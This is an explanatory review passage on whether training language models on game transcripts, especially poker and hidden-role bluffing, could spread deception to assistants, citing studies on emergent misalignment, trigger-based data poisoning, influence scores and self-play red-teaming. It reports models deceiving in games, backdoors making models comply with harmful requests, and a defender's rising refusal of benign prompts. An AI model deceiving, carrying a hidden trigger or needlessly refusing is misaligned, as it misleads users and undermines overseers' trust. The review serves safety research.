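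Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a conditional effect. In several experiments, models trained only on poisoned examples learned little or nothing of the unwanted trait. Models also trained on clean examples of the same kind of task, without the cue, did learn the trait and showed it mainly when the cue was present. Adding unrelated instruction data instead had a much weaker effect or none.

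They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the cue always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the trait. The regression model tends to link the trait to the task because the task is the larger part of the prompt. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so adding them shifts the link to the cue. The experiments used language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and data built for the purpose. With enough poisoned examples, one of the language models learned the trait without any clean data, which the regression model does not explain.

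Saxena's models needed no contrasting examples, while those of Clarke and colleagues did. The prominence of the cue may explain the difference. Saxena's tags surrounded every answer, whereas most of the experiments by Clarke and colleagues used a single name in the user's message. If so, a model could probably learn to recognise a game without contrasting examples, since the prompt may begin with a page of rules. It might need them to learn finer distinctions, such as which players lie. A test of a model trained only on games could then miss an effect that would appear if the same transcripts were mixed with similar but honest dialogue.

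### Which assistant tasks look like games

None of these studies trained a model on game transcripts, so applying their results to games is an inference. Game transcripts typically contain rules, a side for the model to play and a request for a legal move in a fixed format. Ordinary conversations with an assistant contain none of these, so $q$ in the calculation above would be close to zero. The standard questions would then probably reveal little, even if games made up a large share of the mixture. Any spillover would be more likely to appear in tasks that resemble games.

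Commercial assistants already respond to accidental features of their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for prompts that a model answers in the wrong way. When a message from a parent said they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated it as an amusing riddle. GPT-5.1 wrote a program in response to a few plain sentences beginning with "if". The researchers could not inspect the training data of those models, but they traced similar failures in the open model Tülu 3 to particular parts of its data. Most of the failures were behaviours that would be harmless in another context, and a bluff outside a game would be the same kind of error.

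Bluffing is permitted where the model learns it, which weakens the comparison with poisoned recipes. However, two experiments also used behaviour that was acceptable in its training context. In one, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question included a similar note about preparing a class. A comparison model trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples also stayed near zero, at 0.3%, so the permission was enough to prevent the misaligned answers in one of the two models.

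The other experiment is closer to what one would expect from bluffing. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on 1,000 examples of sound advice to keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. The rate of misaligned answers to such questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%, while the rate on the eight standard questions stayed below 1%. The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, and rewording them reduced the effect but did not remove it. A game-trained assistant might likewise behave well in general but still bluff in a setting that looked enough like poker.

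A game's format alone is a poor guide to when a player should lie. In the invented Werewolf game, the turn with the lie had the same rules and layout as all the others. Anna's turn differed because she had a secret and would gain if the others believed something false. If a model learned a cue for deception from such data, it would more plausibly be that combination than the presence of rules or a score. By that reasoning, some assistant tasks are much closer to these games than others:

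| Task | What it shares with poker or Werewolf | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a price for a user | Opposed interests, a secret limit, alternating turns | The other side has not agreed to a game in which lying is allowed |
| Competing with other agents for a contract or for computing time | Rivals, private information, a winner | The agents may never talk to one another |
| Writing code or a report for a score | A number to maximise, a fixed output format | There is usually no opponent and nothing to hide |

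Negotiation seems the most exposed of the three.

Models already react to some of these features. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which each agent has a goal, some have information that others lack, and nobody tells them to deceive. Every frontier model in the study deceived, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. *Four Bridges* notes that the same conditions are common where companies deploy agents. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that models made more self-interested choices when a realistic scenario included explicit numerical payoffs. But in *Lying to Win* (2026), telling GPT-4o and two other models that they could win or lose did not make them deceive, although a threat of shutdown did for some. High starting rates like those in *Four Bridges* also limit what a game could show about the effects of training, because a model that already deceived in every round could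 not get measurably worse.

Written reasoning might reduce the spillover from game transcripts. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, under a system prompt that told the model to give them as if playing a game. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 18.4% of the standard questions. When the training answers came from a model that reasoned first, the rate was 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the training data and 3.1% when it was kept. The reasoning may have helped by stating an innocent purpose for each wrong answer. Anna's reasoning would also state a purpose, but hers is to make the other players believe something false. Training a model on its own answers also reduced conditional misalignment in some models, which is relevant to self-play because it too trains a model on its own output.

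A developer could also add benign examples that share the relevant features of the games. Bakman and colleagues found that 50 good answers about users' privacy were enough to return misalignment on that subject to its original level, while 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. For games, the closest equivalent would be negotiations in which the assistant keeps its limit secret without saying anything false. Honest turns by villagers might not work, because most villagers have nothing to hide. If the results of Clarke and colleagues carry over, such turns could even help a model learn that players with a secret are the ones who lie.

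## Number, variety and kind of harmful examples

Two mixtures with the same share of harmful data can have very different effects, because the outcome also depends on the number of distinct examples, their tasks and wording, and the length of training. Researchers have varied each of these factors, mostly in experiments that trained on harmful data alone, so the misalignment rates they found tend to be higher than those from diluted mixtures.

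### The number of distinct examples

A few hundred pieces of bad advice can be enough to misalign a small model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on Wang and colleagues' data sets of bad advice about careers, education and car maintenance. They used 5,900 examples for each topic and tested the models on 44 questions. The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of that advice (295 examples) could produce a slightly higher rate, while training on 1% (59 examples) had little effect.

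A smaller data set also means less training. With 16 examples per update, 295 examples provide about 18 updates and 59 provide only about four. Paulo and colleagues therefore ran a second version, repeating the examples until every model had received about the same number of updates. In this version, the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The 59 examples ranked most influential produced most of the misalignment of the full set, and the 59 ranked lowest produced hardly any.

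This is weak evidence about variety more broadly. All the examples in a set came from the same model and covered one subject, so a random 295 probably contained most of what a model could learn from the other 5,605. The rates are also high partly because some test questions are requests for safety advice, which is close to the training data.

### Why some examples matter more than others

Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, without retraining the model once for every example. Paulo and colleagues first collected answers from the misaligned model and had a judge score them. From these they computed the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the misaligned answers more probable and the aligned ones less so. For each training example, they then computed the direction in which that example pushes the parameters. An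 example scores high if the two directions agree. In the standard formula, increasing the weight $w_m$ of example $m$ changes a measure of behaviour $\phi$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m,$$

where $\nabla\phi$ is the gradient of the behaviour and $\nabla \ell_m$ the gradient of the loss on that example. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss, and corrects for the fact that training moves parameters more easily in some directions than in others. $H$ is too large to compute exactly, so the researchers approximated it. Simply measuring the angle between the two gradients worked almost as well.

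Because these scores are estimates, they checked them by retraining the model on selected parts of the data, with 12 runs for each selection:

| Bad career advice used for training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All of it | about 45% |
| All but a random 20% | about 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| The most influential 5% | up to 60% |
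| The least influential 5% | about 20% |

The same number of bad-advice examples could produce a rate of 60% or 20%, depending on which ones were used. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, presumably because they had been diluting the others. One of the most influential answers tells a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for NASA to offer a job as a lead scientist. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. More influential answers tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but these qualities predicted the influence scores only moderately well, and Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the remaining variation.

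Part of the difference is in how thoroughly the model learned the bad behaviour. After training on the least influential 20% of the data, it gave bad advice in the trained subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Rankings from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and it was sometimes negative for careers and education. Another model's scores still helped somewhat in choosing which examples to remove, but usually less than the model's own scores.

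If the effects of turns in game transcripts are equally uneven, a few turns could cause most of the spillover. Counting the lies would not identify those turns, and a list of them made for one model might not suit another.

### Topic, task and format

Variety can mean more subjects or more kinds of task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summary). They trained a separate model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved as tutors in all three subjects, much more than models trained on harmful critiques did. Misalignment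 also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

The same pattern appeared in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, where the similarity of tasks and subjects could be set exactly. The change also spread more widely from tasks this model had already learned well, though this finding rests on only six tasks. Each model in both experiments was trained on a single combination of task and subject, so the results show how far the effect of one kind of example spreads, but not what a mixture of several kinds would do.

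The format of harmful examples can affect misalignment even when their content stays the same. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises in which a function returns the advice. They did the same with odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turned insecure code into conversations about code. Changing only the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They conclude that the advice format produces more misalignment because it more closely resembles the test questions.

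The same researchers tested this idea on 822 questions from real users, chosen because a model could plausibly give each a harmful answer. For every question $x$, they recorded the original model's activations $h_x$ and compared them with the average $\bar h$ over the training prompts, using the distance

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h_x \cdot \bar h}{\lVert h_x \rVert \, \lVert \bar h \rVert}.$$

They then fine-tuned the model on the harmful data and had a judge score its answers. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before the fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, since they come from the best-performing layer of each model. For the advice data,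 the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, which leave more room for a harmful answer. Askin and colleagues found independently that open-ended questions produce more misalignment.

A Werewolf transcript differs from an ordinary request for advice in subject, task and format, so behaviour learned from game data should spread less to ordinary conversations than behaviour learned from bad advice. By the same reasoning, a new game played in free conversation would add more risk than several new board games.

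Format may also affect which internal changes a developer should look for. In one open model, Li and colleagues computed misalignment directions, each the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. The directions found after training on medical and on financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. A warning signal developed on bad advice might therefore fail on game transcripts.

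### Openly harmful examples are not always worse

The experiments do not show a simple relationship between how blatant the harm in the training data is and how much misalignment it causes. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. This seems to contradict the finding that the most influential career advice was plainly wrong. Scoring may account for some of the difference in misalignment, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues classed as incoherent and excluded.

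Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, compared four harmful data sets on Qwen2.5-32B. They had the training answers rated for how openly harmful they were, then fine-tuned all of the model's parameters on each set:

| Training data | Openness of the harm (rating) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
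| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most openly harmful set caused less than a third as much misalignment as the medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the effect depends on how close the trained behaviour already lies to general misbehaviour inside the model. Four data sets are enough to refute the idea that more open harm always causes more misalignment, but too few to establish Drake and Eberstadt's explanation. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuning run per model, and the financial and sports sets had no matching good advice for comparison. The sets may also differ in unintended ways, which is a serious possibility because Rao and colleagues found that misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

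The method of training also affected the result. Many researchers save computing power with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, often 32 or less, so training can change the model in relatively few ways. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code with $r = 1$, the model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. The rate fell to 1.3% with $r = 64$ and to about 0.3% when they trained all the parameters. Their explanation is that a tightly restricted update cannot build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it shifts the model's general character instead. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and bad medical advice caused plenty of misalignment even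 when they trained every parameter. Still, an inexpensive LoRA experiment on game transcripts could give a different answer from the full training run it was meant to represent.

### Training length as a form of dose

How strongly a model learns from harmful examples depends on the number and size of the updates as well as the number of examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the training loss to measure how much the model had learned. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules for training on risky financial advice, but none clearly produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

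Schreiber and Goldstein were more optimistic because the models in their experiments learned the narrow task before becoming misaligned. They trained on insecure code for about 40 updates of 128 examples each, saved the model at regular intervals, and compared each saved version with a matching version trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant difference in alignment up to update 8. By then it had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in another. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last saved version without it had learned 75% to 100% of the skill, averaging 93%.

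Stopping early is therefore a plausible precaution for insecure code, though the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a small one. It worked less well with medical data, where it could prevent a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. OLMo 3 7B was also fully misaligned after about 18 updates on only 295 examples of bad career advice. Whether misalignment appears late in training thus depends on the task, model and learning rate, so these results do not establish a safe number of examples.

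Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. How much misalignment the same set of programs causes evidently depends on the learning rate.

A safeguard that works at first can also fail with longer training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises changes in selected internal features of the model. The method was reliable for a single pass through the data, but the misalignment eventually returned with further passes.

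Self-play makes early stopping harder to apply. A model trained on a coding data set learns a fixed skill, and a developer can see when the model has nearly mastered it. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the model, so the task's difficulty never settles and there is no natural point to stop.

### Harmless but unusual data

Some misalignment appears even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Position* reports a misalignment rate of 5.88% for Llama 3.1 8B after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Zhang and colleagues collected real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers also did, to a lesser degree.

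The scoring also adds uncertainty. In a separate test for *Position*, the researchers rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Matched controls give a much clearer result. When Domingues and colleagues trained matched copies of eight open models on good answers, misalignment barely increased. Drake and Eberstadt's models showed about 1% misalignment after training on good medical advice, and Wang and colleagues saw none from correct advice or secure code. Emergent misalignment from bad advice therefore comes from the answers and not just from fine-tuning.

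These findings are compatible, because good medical advice is close to what an assistant already writes, whereas praise for out-of-tune recorders is not. Unusual data may weaken a model's earlier safety training just by pulling it away from its normal way of answering. Game transcripts are also unusual, with their roles, legal moves and private reasoning about opponents, so even a model trained on honest Werewolf play might give misaligned answers to the standard questions a few per cent of the time. Comparing that model with one trained on deceptive play would separate the effect of unusual data from the effect of lying, provided the transcripts were equally long and the training equally intense.

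### Count or share

Much of the research on data poisoning suggests that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase, the trigger, appeared. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

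The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and continued to refuse them without it. How often it complied with the trigger present depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean data made little difference.

The simplified calculation for cued misbehaviour suggests why clean data offers so little protection here. If there are $n$ harmful examples and $m$ benign ones, the earlier condition becomes

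$$n\,g > m\,q\,c,$$

where $g$ and $c$ are again the gain and cost per example, and $q$ is the fraction of benign examples that contain the cue. Clean text practically never contains the trigger, so $q$ is zero and the amount of clean data drops out. What remains is the number of examples a model needs to learn the association at all, which the calculation does not predict. A general change of character is different, because it affects the model's answers to every prompt. Then $q$ is 1, every benign example can count against the change, and the ratio of $n$ to $m$ matters.

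Two results on bad advice fit this distinction. Training on 295 bad career answers alone misaligned OLMo 3 7B about as much as training on the full set did. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's misalignment score stayed at 0% after training on 300 wrong health answers mixed with 5,700 correct ones. The models, subjects and judges all differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but such a large gap would be hard to explain if a fixed number of bad examples were enough to cause broad misalignment.

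Clarke and colleagues tested cued behaviour in a better-controlled experiment with a harmless trait. They trained Gemma 3 4B to name birds, using obsolete 19th-century names when the user was called Michael. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes answered Michael as if it were living in the 19th century. With 600 old-fashioned examples, adding 20,000 modern ones raised the rate of such answers from at most 10% to 77.3%. With the same total but only 100 old-fashioned examples, the rate was 7.7%. Both changes lowered the share of old-fashioned examples, but the effect weakened only when their number also fell. The model needed a minimum number of old-fashioned examples, but they could be a small share of the data.

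Later training can weaken even a well-learned trigger. Souly and colleagues found that a trigger's effect slowly declined as they continued training on clean text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poisoned documents made up at most 0.01% of a 4-billion-parameter model's initial training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The effect of harmful examples therefore depends on when they appear in training as well as how many there are.

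A habit of deceiving only in game-like settings could depend mostly on the number of game transcripts, so a developer could not rely on adding other data to prevent it. A general decline in honesty should depend more on the share of game data in the mixture and on how much of the remaining data rewards honesty. The figure of 250 does not apply to either effect, because writing gibberish after a fixed phrase is one simple response, whereas a Werewolf player has to decide from its role and the state of the game whether a lie would help.

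## Self-play on zero-sum games for reasoning and for safety

Developers train models on games mainly to improve their reasoning, so the game data most likely to reach an assistant is the kind and amount that improves reasoning. *SPIRAL* (June 2025) gives figures for this from three hand-written games, and *GameSmith* (October 2026) gives figures from 29 game families. Safety training also uses self-play, with one model as both attacker and defender.

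### One model in both seats

The two sides of a game, or seats, are often unequal, since the player who moves first in Tic-Tac-Toe has an advantage. If the algorithm compared every result with a single overall average, it would favour turns from the better seat just for coming from that seat. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each game $G$ and seat $p$. It is a running average that moves 5% of the way towards each new result $R_p$:

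$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p.$$

In its basic form, the update to the model's parameters $\theta$ is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} \left(R_p - b_{G,p}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G).$$

For each turn $t$ that seat $p$ took, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the response $y_t$ more probable, given what the player could see, $s_t$. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by the result minus the baseline, sums these products over both seats' turns, and takes a small step of size $\eta$.

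By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of the self-play games. In a single game with those odds and no draws, the baselines would settle near 0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second. After subtracting the baseline, a win would count as 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second. Training failed without separate baselines. The model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

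Because $y_t$ includes the private reasoning, a bluff that wins a hand of poker also makes the planning behind it more probable.

The paper's results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no training as an assistant, show what developers gain from this:

| Training | Average score on eight reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning transcripts from a larger model | 39.7 |
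| Imitating 52,000 transcripts | 39.7 |
| Self-play on negotiation only | 40.0 |
| Self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe only | 41.3 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Mathematics problems, then self-play on all three games | 47.9 |

Poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained from the three games. A cautious developer who left out poker because it involves bluffing would lose the most useful of the three, at least for this model. But training on ordinary mathematics problems did slightly better than all the games together, and self-play after that training added only about two points. Models with more prior training also gained less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs improved by 1.4.

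The opponent mattered as much as the game. When Qwen3-4B-Base learned poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its reasoning score fell slightly, to 33.4. In the same kind of training, its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had found weaknesses in one opponent's play without learning to reason better. When the model played a copy of itself that improved along with it, its win rate stayed close to 50%.

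These reasoning gains are a form of spillover, since the training did not include the test subjects. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, explicit calculation of expected value appeared in 78% of the poker games and 28% of the mathematics solutions. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, though that is a normal way to do mathematics even without poker training.

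Liu and colleagues also tested the models on an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, in which one player knows a fact and tries to mislead the other about it. Training on all three games raised the win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6% to 84.0%. Most of this improvement probably reflects better play in general rather than greater skill at lying, because training on Tic-Tac-Toe alone raised the win rate to 79.9%, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model reached 75.5% with no game training. The win rate also combines skill at misleading an opponent with skill at seeing through one.

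### Many games, few transcripts

A model trained on only three games can run out of things to learn from them. Two good players of Tic-Tac-Toe always draw, and a draw gives little information about which moves were better. In Li and colleagues' runs, draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31% on the three SPIRAL games, but stayed between about 3% and 15% on their own larger collection.

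To build that collection, the researchers had GPT-5 invent games within three templates. Fixed code dealt out the hidden information and assigned the rewards, so GPT-5 wrote only the parts specific to each game, such as the rules for which moves are legal and which hand is stronger. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the description alone, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions gave different results. In a test with planted faults, only this comparison caught a game that declared the loser the winner. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection.

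Training had two stages. In the first, distillation, a smaller model imitated a larger one, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Base the same number of training tokens from several sources and tested it on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, logic and spatial tasks:

| What Qwen3-4B-Base imitated | Average score on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
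| Nothing | 45.5 |
| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Mathematics and logic problems, no games | 60.8 |
| The 29 game families | 62.5 |

The games raised the score by 17 points, while ordinary reasoning problems written out by the same teacher raised it by 15.3, so the games' advantage was 1.7 points. On another model, Mistral NeMo, ordinary problems did better than games by 5.8 points. A stronger reason for using games may be that they can also supply rewards in the second stage.

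The second stage was self-play, and the size of the collection made SPIRAL's baselines unreliable, because a run visits each variant only a few times. Li and colleagues replaced them with an average of two estimates:

$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average result of the $K$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The second estimate, $m$, is predicted from the game's rules, size and seat by a model fitted to all earlier results. With five plays of each game and $\kappa = 4$, the two estimates have equal weight. Self-play raised the score from 62.5 to 64.9 with this baseline, and to 62.7 with SPIRAL's baselines on the same games. On three other models, self-play with this baseline added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, while the distillation scores come from the end of training,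 so the smallest of these gains may not be real.

The most useful experiments on dose and diversity are by Li and colleagues, who varied the number of families and the number of transcripts separately, using distillation only. With the number of transcripts fixed, going from 4 families to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5, with the largest gain between 4 and 8. With all 29 families, the score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 transcripts and then levelled off, reaching 62.5 with the full set of 8,208.

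A developer interested in reasoning therefore has good reason to add new games, but not thousands more transcripts of the same ones. Differences of about a point are weak evidence, however, because training on 23 families gave a higher score than training on all 29 did in the main comparison. The choice of games may also matter. Training on the three SPIRAL games gave a score of 60.6, above the average for four families drawn at random, though the amounts of data may have differed.

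The word "transcripts" may also overstate how many games the model saw. *GameSmith* calls the 8,208 items "trajectories" in one place and "records", which are single decisions, in another. Eight passes over 8,208 separate items, at 32 items per update, would take exactly the 2,056 updates reported. If each item is one decision, 1,000 items could come from little more than 100 games of nine or ten moves, the length SPIRAL's models played late in training. The number of updates was also fixed for each distillation run, so a smaller set probably meant more repetition rather than less training.

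In a control experiment, Li and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning from the game data and kept only the moves. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 28.8, far below its starting point, because it had learned to answer immediately. Three larger models put 68% to 79% of their answers on the mathematics, knowledge and logic tests in square brackets, like moves in a game. They put none in square brackets when the training data included the reasoning. The tests asked for answers in the same kind of box as the games did, which probably served as a cue. An unwanted habit from games can evidently spread to unrelated questions, and whether it does can depend on how the transcripts present the move.

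### Which of these games reward misleading an opponent

Including the three originals, the 29 families divide almost evenly between games with nothing to hide and games with private information:

| Template | Families | What a player can hide | Does misleading the opponent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing pieces on a grid | 14 | Nothing but its plans | No false signal about the state of the game is possible, though a player can set traps |
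| Betting on hidden cards | 10 | Its cards | Yes, by betting on a weak hand |
| Negotiating over resources | 5 | How much it values each resource | Sometimes, by making offers that disguise what it wants |

In Kuhn poker, bluffing is part of the best strategy. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King. Suppose a player with the Queen has passed and now faces a bet of one chip. The other player holds either the King or the Jack, with equal probability. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two if the bet is a bluff and loses two if it is not. If the bet is a bluff with probability $q$, calling returns

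$$2q - 2(1-q) = 4q - 2,$$

which equals the −1 from folding when $q = \tfrac14$. If the opponent always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a fraction $\beta$ of the time, then $q = \beta/(1+\beta)$, and $\beta$ must be one third. A player who bluffed less often would win less with the King, because the Queen would always fold. A player who bluffed more often would lose to a Queen that always called. Further self-play will therefore not train the bluffs away. If it works, it trains the model to bluff at the right rate.

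*GameSmith* also adjusts the credit for each decision by how good the player's position already was. It uses $R - b - 0.5\,V$, where $V$ is a number between −1 and 1 that in the betting games depends largely on the strength of the hand. With $b = 0$, a win counts 1.5 if the hand was valued at −1 and 0.5 if it was valued at 1, so successful bluffs produce especially large updates. The same correction applies when the player folds the weak hand, so it does not change which choice the training favours on average.

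Players in *GameSmith* never need to say anything false. They bet, fold, pick a trade from a menu, or accept or refuse one, and any plan to mislead stays in their private reasoning. The negotiation game in *SPIRAL* allows more talk, and Liu and colleagues list strategic communication among the skills it requires. But these games encourage dishonesty much less than hidden-role games, which reward lying in speech.

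Neither paper reports any test of safety or of honesty outside the games. One of the 13 benchmarks in *GameSmith* is called Web of Lies, but it is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. Both papers also draw most of their detailed evidence from base models, which have not been trained to behave as assistants and so have no such behaviour to lose. Neither method penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour during self-play. It is therefore unknown whether the bluffing did any harm, even for the models whose reasoning improved most.

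### Self-play that made models safer

Adversarial self-play can also improve an assistant's conduct when the reward covers it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a method called Self-RedTeam to train one model to attack and defend itself. The method dates from the same month as SPIRAL, which Mickel Liu also worked on.

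The attacker receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request as something acceptable, and to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model acts as judge and decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. If each part of the reward has a size of 1, the possible outcomes are:

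| Request | Defender's response | Reward for harmlessness | Reward for refusing correctly | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helps, without harm | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

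Smaller rewards encourage both players to use the required format and the attacker to preserve the intent of the original request.

In poker, the program calculates the reward only from cards and chips, so a win by bluffing earns as much as the same win with a good hand. In Self-RedTeam, the judge penalises harmful answers and needless refusals in the model's text. It does not penalise deception as such, and the attacker earns its reward largely by disguising the purpose of its prompts.

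This difference in reward changes what perfect play looks like. Perfect play in Kuhn poker includes bluffing, but Liu and colleagues prove that their defender never gives an answer the judge considers unsafe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could always send that prompt and hold the defender to the worst possible score. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which is always safe, so the strategies would not be in equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and it covers only what the judge can recognise.

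The researchers tested the method on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also trained models only as defenders, on a fixed set of requests, and added an imitation loss to some runs. The results for Qwen2.5-14B Instruct show the effect of each part:

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
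| None | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Attacker and defender | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with imitation | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Attacker and defender, with imitation | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model considerably harder to trick without making it refuse more of these harmless requests. The models also improved on tests that used other judges or fixed labels, so the gain does not seem to come from overfitting to one judge. However, on harmless requests written to look like attacks, the same model's compliance fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9%. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained without private reasoning, its compliance on that test fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

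The researchers added the imitation loss because reinforcement learning alone had damaged the model's ordinary conversation, lowering its win rate to about 21%. Alongside the game, they trained the model to imitate 30,000 answers that the original model had written to benign prompts. This restored the win rate but lost some of the safety gain, as the success rate of disguised requests rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. Mixing in ordinary examples can evidently weaken a good effect of game training, much as diluting bad advice weakens its effects. Even with imitation, the model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 80.4% to 74.3%, although defender-only training without imitation had lowered it further, to 68.5%.

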